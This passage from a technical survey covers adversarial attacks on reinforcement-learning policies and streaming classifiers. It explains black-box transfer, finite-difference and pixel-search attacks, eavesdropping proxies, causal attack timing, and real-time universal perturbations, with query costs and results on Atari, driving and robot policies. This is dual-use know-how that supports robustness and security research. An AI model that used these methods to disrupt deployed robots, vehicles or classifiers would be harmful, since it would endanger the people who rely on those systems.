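The ANYmal percentages here come from the raw rewards. The paper gives 45.4% for STAR, which equals ANYmal's loss divided by Aliengo's baseline of 0.941. The ranking is the same either way.

STAR's lead over FGSM is large, but its lead over DI²-FGSM on Aliengo is only about two standard errors. Aliengo was also fairly unstable without any attack, falling about once every 215 control steps, or roughly every two seconds. ANYmal is the better test because it fell only once every 4,000 steps without an attack, compared with once every 134 under attack.

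### Transfer from another policy

Huang and colleagues tried the oldest black-box attack, in which the attacker computes FGSM perturbations on a separately trained policy and adds them to the victim's observations. The attacker needs no access to the victim's network.

The attacker's main burden is training the second policy. The Atari policies that Qu and colleagues attacked had each trained for 40 million steps, and a substitute of similar quality would need about as much training. The attacker also needs access to the environment to train in. Xiao and colleagues note that the experiments of Huang and colleagues assume the attacker has this access and knows the victim's training algorithm. Assuming access to the environment is reasonable for an Atari game, but an attacker targeting a warehouse robot would need a good simulator of somebody else's warehouse.

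Xiao and colleagues tested transfer attacks in TORCS with perturbations of up to 0.05 and 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. These attacks reduced the victim's reward, but by less than the other black-box attacks on single observations that they tried.

### Imitating the victim

A policy trained separately on the same task may have learned to play it differently. The attacker can get closer by training the substitute, usually called a surrogate, to copy this particular victim. Xiao and colleagues collect pairs of an observation $s_i$ and the victim's Q-values for it, $q_i^T$, and then minimise

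$$\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{q_i^{T}}{\tau}\Big)\cdot\ln\frac{\mathrm{softmax}(q_i^{T}/\tau)}{\mathrm{softmax}(q_i^{S})},$$

where $q_i^S$ are the surrogate's Q-values and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the target favours the best action. The sum is zero when the two networks agree on every example. After that the attack is ordinary FGSM on the surrogate.

In TORCS, this attack did more damage than transfer, whether or not the surrogate shared the victim's architecture. Each training example takes one query, and the attacker can use whatever observations come along. But the attacker also needs the victim's Q-values, and there is no reason for a deployed system to publish its ratings of actions it did not take.

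### Finite differences

An attacker who can query the victim freely can skip the surrogate and measure the gradient directly. The procedure is to raise one pixel by a small amount $h$, read the loss, lower it by the same amount, read the loss again, and divide the difference by $2h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{L(s+h e_i)-L(s-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per pixel, so a picture of 84 by 84 pixels takes 14,112. Treating all four pictures of a frame stack separately would take 56,448.

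Xiao and colleagues use fewer queries by relying on the tendency of large gradients to cluster. Their method measures the gradient at a random sample of pixels, keeps the pixels where it exceeds a threshold, measures their neighbours, and repeats. Ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image, and a hundred rounds took about 6,000. The damage in TORCS was similar to that of the full method, which beat transfer. This is probably helped by FGSM using only the sign of each gradient entry, so a rough estimate is enough.

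"Query access" can mean that an attacker sees the policy's scores (Q-values or probabilities) or only its chosen action. Finite differences need the scores. Changing one pixel slightly almost never changes the chosen action, so nearly every difference computed from actions alone is zero. Most attacks described as needing only queries assume that the attacker can see the scores.

### Searching for a few pixels

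Qu and colleagues also use the victim's scores but never estimate a gradient. Their attacker may change only a few pixels, or even just one, and uses a genetic algorithm to search for the best position and brightness. The algorithm keeps a population of ten candidate perturbations, scores each by the gap $\tilde D$, carries over the best, and recombines and mutates candidates to fill the next generation. The search stops as soon as the gap is positive or after 400 evaluations. The attacker skips frames on which the policy spreads its probability widely across actions, because it assumes that a policy is most confident where the choice matters most. In Pong, it attacks the frames in which the ball is near the paddle.

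One study attacked policies from four training algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel cut the reward of all four policies by more than half. The DQN policy did worst, with its score falling from 224 to 13.7 when the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames out of about 535. In Qbert, changing two pixels per attacked frame cut a DQN policy's score from 10,000 to 0.

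"Minimalistic" refers to the number of pixels and frames changed. The chosen pixel can go from black to white, a far larger change than an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 allows, so these results don't show that the policies are more fragile than Huang and colleagues found. The small number of queries is more informative. Six searches of at most 400 evaluations each, plus one query per frame to check the policy's confidence, total fewer than 3,000 queries for the whole episode. Full finite differences use nearly five times as many on a single image.

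The search is even shorter when it starts from the perturbation that worked on the previously attacked frame. Qu and colleagues found that reusing that perturbation sometimes succeeded without any search.

### Eavesdropping

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) describes an attacker who can neither access the training environment nor query the target policy. The attacker can intercept and alter the observations, but can at most eavesdrop on the other signals. In the paper's example, a vehicle sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which returns actions on a separate channel. Encryption might hide only some of these signals, so the paper distinguishes four cases by what the attacker sees: only observations, or states (S), observations and rewards (SR), observations and actions (SA), or all three (SRA).

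In each case the attacker trains a proxy, a network that learns some task related to the victim's, and computes FGSM-style perturbations on it.

- With actions (SA), the proxy is an imitator that predicts the victim's next action. Unlike the surrogate of Xiao and colleagues, it needs no Q-values.
- With rewards (SR), the proxy is an assessor that predicts the victim's future return, so it learns an estimate of $V$.
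- With observations alone (S), the proxy predicts the next frame. Inkawhich and colleagues call it a psychic. It has some chance of working because the paddle's movement from one frame to the next gives away the action, so hiding the action channel protects the victim less than one might expect.

Each proxy trained on a buffer of 100,000 examples, which was refilled after 30 passes in batches of 64, until it reached 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, this requires about 5.3 million observed steps. At 15 decisions a second, the attacker would have to observe the victim for about four days, though without disturbing it.

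The victims were policies trained with DQN or PPO, another common training algorithm, on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Random noise alone hurt ordinarily trained policies, so Inkawhich and colleagues trained their victims with noise to make sure that any damage came from the attack. They then compared attacks using the proxies with attacks transferred from a full surrogate trained in the victim's own environment. The imitator did about as much damage as the surrogate in all four games. The assessor generally needed larger perturbations for the same effect. The psychic was generally weaker than the imitator but roughly matched it in Breakout, where the current frame and the action fully determine the next frame.

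The assessor's result is also evidence about attacks on $V$. The only label available is the network's own output, which would make the loss zero, so Inkawhich and colleagues add a small constant to the label. Raising the loss then lowers the estimate of $V$. They attribute the assessor's weakness to noisy value estimates, which may be part of the reason, but the worked example above suggests that even a perfect estimate would often produce the wrong perturbation.

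When the attacker can observe states, rewards and actions (SRA), they combine the proxies to choose when to attack. One network predicts the next frame for each possible action, the assessor estimates the value of each predicted frame, and the attacker acts when those values differ widely. This method did better than attacking at random times but worse than timing attacks using a surrogate's Q-values.

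### Which routes work in a live episode

| Route | What the attacker needs | Cost | Repeated queries on one observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The training environment | Training a full policy; no queries | No |
| Imitation from Q-values | The victim's Q-values for many observations | One query per example | No |
| Finite differences | Scores for inputs of the attacker's choice | 14,112 queries per picture, or roughly 1,200 to 6,100 with adaptive sampling | Yes |
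| Pixel search | Scores for inputs of the attacker's choice | Up to 400 queries per attacked frame | Yes |
| Eavesdropping | The observations, and preferably the actions | About 5 million observed steps | No |

Transfer requires many resets, but they happen in the attacker's own copy of the environment before the episode starts. Imitation and eavesdropping attacks are also prepared beforehand, and during the episode they require one backward pass through the attacker's own network.

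Finite differences and pixel search require hundreds or thousands of queries to the policy on the same observation. A running policy processes each observation once and then acts, so neither attack works as stated in a live episode. Both become possible if the attacker can query a second copy of the policy. Xiao and colleagues consider this realistic where a company ships the agent to customers as a program or offers it as an online service. If the policy has internal memory, the attacker must also keep the copy's memory in sync with the victim's.

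Even with a copy, speed remains a problem. At 15 decisions a second, full finite differences require more than 200,000 queries a second, and the adaptive version that needs the fewest still requires about 18,000. Xiao and colleagues classify the full method as too slow for real time. Qu and colleagues consider slower victims, such as systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, where an attacker might have time to search between a measurement and the resulting decision.

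### Are white-box attacks always stronger?

The best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible black-box attack, if both attackers have the same budget, timing and other knowledge. An attacker with the weights can run the network privately to get the answer to any query a black-box attacker might make, and so can do anything the black-box attacker can.

But FGSM is far from the best use of white-box access. Suppose a driving policy can hold its speed, brake or swerve, and that it loses 1 point for braking needlessly and 20 for swerving. Small perturbations can cause either mistake. FGSM raises the loss on *hold speed*, and if braking is the policy's second choice, the car brakes. A black-box attacker who had tried both perturbations in earlier episodes and compared the scores would make the car swerve. Learned attackers do this on a larger scale, training on how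 much reward the victim loses without seeing its weights.

The experiments partly separate the effect of what the attacker optimised from the effect of having the weights, and what the attacker optimised mattered more. STAR and FGSM both have the victim's weights, but STAR did more than twice as much damage. Xiao and colleagues got a similar result in TORCS, where a network trained to produce return-lowering perturbations beat FGSM with the same white-box access. They also tested an attack that averages gradients over the first frames of an episode, and it did nearly as much damage with finite-difference estimates as with true gradients. These tests favour black-box attackers, though, because the simulator is paused while they make as many queries as they want.

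Access to the victim's weights clearly helps when an attacker optimises a perturbation over many steps. On Aliengo, 20 steps of PGD on the victim's own network did nearly twice the damage of FGSM's single step. Inkawhich and colleagues tried an iterative attack on their proxies and surrogates, and were surprised to find it no better than a single step. They attribute this to the extra steps tailoring the perturbation more closely to the network that produced it, which helps little if the victim is a different network.

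They call the surrogate attack an upper bound, but it is itself a transfer attack. No attacker in that comparison had the victim's weights, so the results do not measure how much less effective a proxy is than true white-box access.

### Published weights

White-box access is often easier to get than it sounds. The policies that Qu and colleagues treated as black boxes came from a public collection of trained agents, so anyone could have downloaded their weights. The weights of some robot policies are now public too, including those of OpenVLA (2024) and Physical Intelligence's π0 (2025), two networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Both learned mainly from demonstrations rather than rewards, but that makes no difference to an attacker who only needs a gradient.

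If an operator installs such a policy unchanged, the attacker already has its weights. More often the operator will first train it further on their own robot and tasks. The attacker then has a close relative of the victim, which should be a much better surrogate than a policy trained from scratch, because Huang and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between policies that have more in common. How much the extra training weakens the attack would have to be measured for each policy.

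Zhang and colleagues instead intend white-box attacks for safety testing, where the tester is the developer and already has the weights, the critic and the simulator. A downloaded file gives an outsider only the weights. It does not include any filter the operator has added, and it does not let the attacker alter the images from the robot's camera.

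## Causal attacks: choosing without knowledge of the future

In a causal attack, the attacker has to act without knowing what will happen next in a live episode, which can't be learned from a downloaded file of weights. "Causal" is used here as in signal processing, where a filter is causal if its output at any moment depends only on inputs that have already arrived. The term is unrelated to causal inference, the statistical study of causes and effects.

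### Definitions and a test

In an episode with observations $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the three kinds of timing differ in what the perturbation $\delta_t$ may depend on, apart from what the attacker knew before the episode:

| Attack | What $\delta_t$ may depend on |
|---|---|
| Strictly causal | $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ |
| Causal | $x_1,\dots,x_t$ |
| Non-causal | $x_1,\dots,x_T$, or the random events that will produce the later observations |

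The last row has to include the clause about random events because later observations depend on the attack itself. If a perturbation makes a Pong policy miss the ball, the next frames show a new serve that would not otherwise have happened. A non-causal attacker can still know in advance how random events will turn out, such as the direction of that serve.

Game theorists have a test that avoids this difficulty. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, apply it to games in which a controller and an adversary act on the same system in continuous time. The adversary's strategy $\sigma$ turns the controller's inputs $u$ into a disturbance $\sigma[u]$. The strategy is non-anticipative if, for every moment $s$,

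$$u_1=u_2 \text{ up to } s \;\Longrightarrow\; \sigma[u_1]=\sigma[u_2] \text{ up to } s.$$

The same test works for an attack on a policy. If two episodes are identical up to and including the observation at step $t$ and differ afterwards, a causal attack chooses the same $\delta_t$ in both. If the perturbations differ, and the attacker is not choosing at random, the attacker must have used information about the future.

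### Causal attackers in control theory

Research on the security of control systems stated this assumption several years before Gong and colleagues applied it to streaming classifiers. In the model of Chen, Kar and Moura (2016), in *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems*, the attacker wants to drive a machine, such as a remote-controlled helicopter, into a chosen state without setting off an alarm. The attacker "causally knows" the sensor outputs. This means that the attack $e_t$ depends only on an information set that grows by one reading and one attack per step:

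$$I_0=\{\tilde y_0\},\qquad I_{t+1}=\{I_t,\ \tilde y_{t+1},\ e_t\}.$$

Here $\tilde y_t$ is the sensor reading before the attacker alters it, so the attack is causal but not strictly causal.

If an attacker must avoid detection at every step, pushing as hard as the detector allows now may leave no permitted move later, because the effects of past attacks persist in the system. Chen and colleagues therefore require each attack to be recursively feasible, meaning that it leaves at least one permitted continuation for all later steps. If the attacker may not raise the alarm rate at all, the best strategy is a linear function of the attacker's current estimates, which is easy to compute during the attack.

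Defenders can rely on causality too. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) study a system in which the attacker controls $k$ of $p$ sensors. The attacker can report any values from those sensors, has unlimited computing power and knows the system's equations. But the attack at time $t$ must be statistically independent of future noise, both in the system and in the uncompromised sensors.

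Their defence runs a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings, on every group of $p-k$ sensors. It accepts a group if the readings differ from the group's estimate by no more than ordinary noise would explain. For an honest sensor, that difference is $e+v$ (leaving out a scale factor), where $e$ is the error of the estimate and $v$ is the sensor's own noise. The proof needs the product $ev$ to average out to zero, which it does if nobody can know $v$ before it occurs. An attacker with foresight could try to steer the estimate so that $e=-2v$. The difference would then be $-v$, which looks like ordinary noise, even though the mean squared error would be four times the noise variance. (The attacked sensor has to pass the same check, which limits how far the attacker can go.)

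Mishra and colleagues need two versions of the assumption. If the defender estimates the state at $t$ from readings up to $t-1$, the attacker is allowed to know the current noise. If the defender also uses the reading at $t$, the attack affects that estimate immediately, so the proof requires that the attacker know neither the current nor the future noise in the honest sensors. A policy that acts on $x_t$ as soon as it arrives resembles the second case.

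*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) found that, in the linear systems covered by its main theorems, a causal attacker needs only the controller's nominal commands to launch an optimal stealthy attack, and that knowing more about the state does not improve the attack.

### What it is worth to see the present

Causal and strictly causal attacks differ by only one observation, but it can matter a great deal. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes. Its three classes of attacker closely match the three definitions. A predictable attacker decides before the genuine vote exists, a value-dependent attacker sees the vote first, and an offline attacker sees the whole sequence of genuine votes in advance.

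Suppose two models are equally good and each wins half the votes. An attacker who overwrites votes with wins for one model, without seeing them first, gains half a win per overwritten vote on average, because half of those votes would have been wins anyway. An attacker who sees each vote before deciding whether to overwrite it changes only losses and gains a full win each time.

Khosravi and Huo publish each ranking with a certificate of how many corrupted votes it can withstand. To guard against value-dependent attackers, the certificate has to count each corrupted vote as roughly twice as damaging as a forged one. Without this adjustment, it fails with probability approaching one against an attacker who flips votes after seeing them. With it, the certificate holds even against offline attackers, provided that the statistical test behind it weights every vote equally, so guarding against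 attackers who see the future requires no further adjustment. The three-stake example had a similar pattern, though in both cases an attack on one item leaves later items unchanged.

A causal attacker may also see the action that the victim has just chosen. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, distinguish adversaries that see the current action before disturbing the system from those that do not. Suppose a robot takes one of two corridors and an attacker can block one. An attacker who sees the choice blocks the robot every time. An attacker who doesn't see it blocks the robot only half the time if the robot chooses at random, but can block it every time if it always takes the left corridor. This is why Wang and colleagues find that the best defence against an adversary that can't see the current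 action may need a randomised policy. A DQN always takes the highest-valued action, so an attacker who has its weights and its current input can compute the action without seeing it.

### The past cannot be rewritten

The definitions limit what the attacker knows. A causal attacker also cannot change an observation that the victim has already received. This matters for any policy with a frame stack, because its input includes earlier observations.

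When a DQN chooses an action at step $t$, its input contains the frames $o_{t-3}$, $o_{t-2}$, $o_{t-1}$ and $o_t$. FGSM computes a perturbation for all four without using information about the future. But by the time the attacker has seen $o_t$, the other three frames are already in the victim's memory, and Tekgul and Marchal point out that FGSM would have to overwrite them. They assume an attacker who can read the victim's memory but not write to it, since one who could write to it could destroy the policy's performance without any adversarial perturbation.

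A small example shows how much this restriction can matter. Each frame is a single number, and the policy compares the newest frame with the three before it, as a policy that watches for motion would. Its preference for *up* over *down* is

$$M_t = 3o_t - o_{t-1} - o_{t-2} - o_{t-3}.$$

Suppose that without an attack, $M_t$ would be 0.4 at each of the next four steps, and that the attacker can change each frame by at most 0.1. The policy moves *down* if $M_t$ is negative. The attack begins at step 1, so earlier frames are clean.

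| Step | Attack on the whole stack | Newest frame only, one step at a time | Newest frame only, planned for step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The attack on the whole stack lowers the newest frame by 0.1 and raises the other three by 0.1, which reduces $M_t$ by 0.6 and flips every decision. It has to lower frame 1 for the first decision and raise the same frame for the next three, which is impossible without access to the memory.

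The attacker in the third column lowers each new frame by 0.1, which is the best choice for the current decision. At step 1 this reduces $M_t$ by 0.3. At step 2 frame 1 is still in the stack but now has a negative weight, so its perturbation cancels a third of the new one's effect. By step 4 the earlier perturbations cancel the new one completely, and the attacker has changed no decision despite perturbing every frame.

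The attacker in the last column raises frames 1 to 3 and lowers frame 4. At first this strengthens the policy's preference for *up*, but at step 4 it has the full effect of an attack on the whole stack. To do this, the attacker must know three steps ahead which decision to target. With a real network, the attacker would also have to predict the future frames, because the gradient depends on them.

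In the example, an equal change to every frame ends up having no effect because the policy responds only to motion. Real policies evidently respond to more than motion. When Tekgul and Marchal added one fixed perturbation to every frame of Pong, changing no value by more than 0.01, a DQN's average score fell from 21 to −19.8.

They also tested a version with a separate perturbation for each of the four positions in the stack. This version works without rewriting the memory only if successive stacks share no frames. If the stacks overlap, each frame moves from one position to the next and would need a new perturbation each time. Tekgul and Marchal describe a victim that builds its input at every fourth observation, which would avoid the problem, but the attack would not work unchanged on a victim with overlapping stacks.

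### Gong and colleagues: predicting the rest of a stream

Gong and colleagues attacked a network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", in one-second recordings. The network classifies the complete recording, but the attacker hears the command as the user speaks it and can disturb only the part still to come. The attacker can add five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and has to decide when to add them. The attacker doesn't know the network's weights but can make unlimited queries for its confidence scores beforehand.

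The attacker learns only at the end whether the bursts worked, which makes it hard to train an attack by trial and error. Gong and colleagues instead trained a network to imitate a non-causal attacker, which they call the expert.

1. The expert takes a complete recording and searches for the five best moments. It uses differential evolution, a method that repeatedly combines and mutates candidate solutions. With ten candidates and 75 rounds, this takes roughly 750 queries per recording.
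2. Gong and colleagues ran the expert on more than 20,000 recordings. They then trained a recurrent network, which reads its input piece by piece, to predict the expert's five moments from only the opening part of a recording.
3. During the attack, the network updates its predictions every hundredth of a second. It emits a burst as soon as the predicted moment has arrived or passed.

At the highest noise level, the causal attack changed the recognised command in 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the expert. At most noise levels, its success rate was 30% to 50% of the expert's. It clearly outperformed random noise. On recordings that neither the recogniser nor the attack network had trained on, its success rate was 42.2%.

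The error analysis suggests that not knowing the future explains little of the attacker's loss of about half its success rate. On average, the bursts came 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's chosen moments. When the network had heard the entire recording, its predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds. Only about 4% of the timing error therefore came from having to act early. Most of it came from imperfect imitation, partly because the expert's random search gives different answers each time it runs.

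However, timing error is only a rough guide to success. In one example, the predictions settled about halfway through the speech, after the attacker had already emitted three of the five bursts. A better test would give the same network the complete recording, let it place all five bursts, and measure how often the attack succeeds.

Later attacks on speech recognition differ in what they predict. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) uses a network to directly predict a perturbation that should work whatever the speaker says next. It avoids generating the next words because there are too many possible continuations. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) uses a language model to continue the transcript so far, and a second model combines the predicted words with the sound to produce the perturbation. Including the predicted words improved the attack by up to 20 percentage points over using sound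 alone. A strictly causal attacker's handicap therefore depends partly on how good the available predictor is, and speech predictors have improved.

### Mladenovic and colleagues: choosing which inputs to attack

The attacker in Gong and colleagues' work has to decide when to disturb a single input. In Mladenovic and colleagues' secretary problem, the attacker instead picks at most $k$ of $n$ separate inputs as they arrive. An input's value is the loss that attacking it would cause.

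The guarantee of about 37% for $k=1$ comes from a short calculation. The attacker watches a fraction $\alpha$ of the stream and then attacks the first input that beats everything seen so far. Suppose the best input of all arrives at point $u$, with the length of the stream set to 1 and $u>\alpha$. The attacker reaches it without having already used the attack only if the best of the earlier inputs was in the watched part, which has probability $\alpha/u$. Averaging over all arrival times gives

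$$\int_\alpha^1 \frac{\alpha}{u}\,du=-\alpha\ln\alpha.$$

This is largest at $\alpha=1/e$, where it is also $1/e$.

VIRTUAL+ is Mladenovic and colleagues' own algorithm for making more than one attack. Suppose $k=2$ and the values arrive in the order 3, 8, 5, 6, 7, 4, 9, 2, 10, 1. The attacker watches the first four and keeps a list of the best two, 8 and 6. The fifth input, 7, beats the lower entry, so the attacker attacks it and replaces the 6 with the 7. The next input, 4, is too low. The 9 beats the 7, so the attacker attacks again. Both attacks have now been used, so the attacker misses the 10. The attacked values total 16, compared with 19 for an attacker with hindsight.

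Their theorem gives the guaranteed share of the hindsight total for a long stream. For $k=2$ it simplifies to

$$f(\alpha)=3\alpha-\alpha^2(3-2\ln\alpha).$$

Its maximum, the 42.7% mentioned earlier, comes from watching the first 38% of the stream.

An attacker without access to the target classifier can't know the true values, so Mladenovic and colleagues let the attacker estimate them with a surrogate. They assume that an input truly among the best $k$ also ranks among the estimated best $k$ with probability at least $\gamma$. The guarantee is then at least $\gamma$ times what it would be with the true values. With $\gamma=0.8$ and $k=2$, the guarantee is about 34%.

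The experiments used image classifiers that the attacker could not query. The attacker computed a perturbation for each image on a surrogate model and used the surrogate's loss to decide which perturbed images to submit. The streams were random orderings of the MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs) test sets. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 submitted attacks that fooled the target.

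| Images and attack | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Choice with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 45.7 | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| MNIST, PGD | 67.9 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 59.2 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 68.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 65.0 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 73.8 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

VIRTUAL+ came within 1.3 points of hindsight in every row, which is far better than its worst-case guarantees. When a long stream arrives in random order, the first part is a good sample of the rest, so the attacker loses little by not knowing the future.

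In the second row, choosing carefully was worse than choosing at random. Mladenovic and colleagues explain that PGD often produces attacks that have a high loss on the surrogate but fail on the target. The hindsight attacker probably ranked attacks by surrogate loss too. They describe it as using the target's true losses, but an attacker that did so could hardly do worse than random choice. If it did use surrogate loss, the last two columns differ only in knowledge of the future, so the gap between them is a good measure of how much an attacker loses by not knowing the future.

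Not knowing the future reduced the success rate more when attacks were few and vulnerable images rare. Against MNIST classifiers trained to resist attacks, 2.1% of randomly chosen FGSM attacks succeeded. With ten attacks per stream, the success rate was 68.2% for VIRTUAL+ and 80.0% when attacks were chosen in hindsight.

### From classifiers to policies

Both studies attack classifiers on streams, where the classifier's decisions don't change what arrives next, as a policy's actions would. Gong and colleagues' problem is closer to attacking a policy that uses a frame stack, because the classifier's decision also depends on parts of the input that the attacker can no longer change. Their method of imitating a non-causal expert could carry over to policies. But a policy makes a decision at every step, so an imperfect imitator would soon lead it into situations that the expert never encountered.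 Gong and colleagues mention dataset aggregation as a possible remedy, in which the expert also labels the situations that the imitator reaches.

In Gong and colleagues' method, the expert's search makes several passes through the stream during training, but the trained network goes through the live recording only once. Mladenovic and colleagues' criticism that the method needs several passes therefore applies only to training.

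The secretary guarantees are harder to apply here because they assume that inputs arrive in random order. In Pong the order isn't random, because the danger to the victim builds up as the ball approaches. If the ten values from the example arrive in rising order, VIRTUAL+ attacks 5 and 6 and gets 11 out of 19. If they arrive in falling order, no later value beats the first four, so an attacker who has to use both attacks is left with 2 and 1. Watching before attacking still helps, and the attacker can watch during earlier episodes.

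### When the future can be computed

Requiring an attack to be causal does not weaken it if the present determines the future. Suppose the game has no randomness, the victim always takes its highest-valued action, and the attacker knows the rules, the current state and the victim's weights. The attacker can then calculate every later frame for any planned series of perturbations, although this takes computation. The attack is still causal under the definition, because two episodes with the same past cannot have different futures. If the attacker sees only the screen, hidden variables can make its predictions wrong.

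Tekgul and Marchal describe Atari games as controlled environments with predictable future states, where episodes of the same game differ little. Attacks that succeed on Atari games may therefore do worse in less predictable environments.

An attack that uses a resettable simulator is harder to classify. The attacker could let an episode run, see where the victim gets into trouble, rewind, and apply a perturbation just before that point. In the final run, each perturbation appears to depend only on earlier frames. But if the simulator repeats the same random events after the reset, the attack is non-causal, because with different random events the attacker would have chosen a different perturbation from the same past. The shared random seed in Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack gives the attacker the same advantage. If each replay draws new random events, the attacker learns only what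 usually happens, and the attack remains causal.

Strong correlation between observations narrows the gap between causal and strictly causal attacks. If a signal has constant variance and each value has a correlation of $\rho$ with the one before, with the rest being fresh noise, the best linear prediction $d$ steps ahead leaves a share $1-\rho^{2d}$ of the variance unexplained. With $\rho=0.99$, that share is 2% after one step, 18% after ten and 87% after a hundred. An attacker one frame behind therefore loses little on average, while one who needs a hundred frames to compute a perturbation is nearly guessing. But the hardest frames to predict may be the ones that matter most, such as those just after a serve.

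Tekgul and Marchal tested an attack on both correlated and uncorrelated inputs. They averaged gradients over a first batch of inputs and applied the resulting perturbation to other inputs. In Atari games this worked about as well as one of their own universal perturbations. On unrelated ImageNet photographs it fooled the classifier at most 30% of the time, compared with a published figure of 78% for a universal perturbation found by iterative search. The two methods differ in more than their reliance on correlation, so that reliance does not explain the whole gap.

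## Attacks fast enough to run in real time

An attacker who alters live observations has to intercept each one, compute a perturbation and pass on the result before the next one arrives. The victim needs part of that time to choose its action. Tekgul and Marchal therefore set the attacker's limit at

$$T_{\max}=\frac{1}{f}-t_{\text{response}},$$

where $f$ is the number of observations per second and $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time the victim takes to process its input and act. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, or 16.7 milliseconds (ms) per frame. A DQN playing Pong took about 0.4 ms to respond, which left the attacker 16.3 ms. For two simulated robots in MuJoCo, the limit was 7.9 ms. An attacker who misses the limit must either pause the environment, which is possible only in a simulator, or apply the perturbation to later observations, where it may no longer work.

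### One perturbation for every observation

The simplest way to meet the limit is to finish the computation before the episode starts, as with a universal perturbation. The three-input policy used earlier to explain FGSM shows how one perturbation can work on many inputs. Its preference for *up* over *down* is $x_1-2x_2+2x_3$, so adding $(-0.1,+0.1,-0.1)$ to any input lowers that preference by 0.5. The policy then switches from *up* to *down* in every state where *up* led by less than 0.5. If the policy already prefers *down*, the perturbation only strengthens that preference.

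A single perturbation therefore cannot make this policy err in both directions. Real networks are nonlinear, which gives the attacker more options, but a universal perturbation may still work largely by pushing the policy towards one or two actions. That would be enough in Pong, because a paddle that always moves down soon misses the ball.

Tekgul and Marchal assume an attacker who has a copy of the victim's network, and the attack has four steps:

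1. **Record.** The attacker watches the victim play one episode and saves every input.
2. **Select.** For each saved state, the attacker turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and computes their variance. States with at least average variance are "critical", because the choice of action matters most there. The attacker discards the rest.
3. **Search.** The attacker goes through the critical states with a perturbation that starts at zero. Whenever it fails to change the action, the attacker adds the smallest correction that does, and then clips the total to the limit $\epsilon$.
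4. **Repeat.** The search ends when one perturbation changes the action in 95% of the critical states, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The correction in step 3 comes from DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current input and moves the input to the nearest point where the policy's chosen action would change. For the three-input policy at $(0.6,0.5,0.4)$, *up* leads by 0.4. The correction is $\frac{0.4}{9}(-1,2,-2)$, about $(-0.04,+0.09,-0.09)$, and it reduces the lead to zero. On a real network, the attacker repeats the correction until the action changes.

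The attack has two versions. UAP-S uses a separate perturbation for each of the four positions in the frame stack, while UAP-O uses one for all four. Tekgul and Marchal also tried a method that skips steps 2 to 4 and takes less computation. It averages the gradients over recorded states and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the average's sign.

### Timings and returns

The timings below are for a DQN playing Pong. The returns are averages over ten episodes at $\epsilon=0.01$ for DQNs playing Pong and Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road.

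| Attack | Time beforehand | Time during play | Return in Pong | Return in Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM on every input | None | 1.3 ms | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaged gradient, computed during the episode | None | 5.3 s | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| Averaged gradient, computed beforehand | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 | 4.0 |

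FGSM easily meets the deadline, but it can't be used because it has to rewrite frames already in the victim's memory. The difference between 1.3 and 0.027 ms would matter only if the attacker's computer were slow or the victim were much faster.

Nearly every attack brought the return to or close to −21, the lowest possible score in Pong, so it is hard to tell from the returns which attack is strongest. The attacks differ more at smaller perturbations, where FGSM did the most damage and UAP-S usually came second. This fits the view of Schott and colleagues that universal perturbations are less effective because the attacker does not tailor them to each observation. Even so, from $\epsilon=0.004$ upwards UAP-S cut the return by more than half for all nine victims, which were DQN, PPO and A2C (another actor-critic method) policies on three games. Random noise had little effect.

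The averaged gradient takes little compute, and it lowered the return at least as much as UAP-S in both games in the table. Selecting critical states and searching with DeepFool therefore made no visible difference to the return at this $\epsilon$, but they did produce smaller perturbations, which should be harder to notice.

On the MuJoCo robots, the attackers could use only the critic's estimate of $V$, and they needed an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.2 to fool the policy effectively. Tekgul and Marchal explain that, as discussed earlier, lowering this estimate need not change the action. They suggest copying the policy network instead and maximising the change in its output.

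### Perturbations computed from the start of an episode

Xiao and colleagues' attack averages gradients over an episode's first $k$ frames, so it needs no recording of an earlier episode. It relies on successive frames being similar enough for the perturbation to work on later ones. The number of frames it needs depends on the game. In Pong, ten were enough for a strong attack. In the TORCS driving simulator, ten were too few and 60 worked reasonably well. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, 160 worked better than 60.

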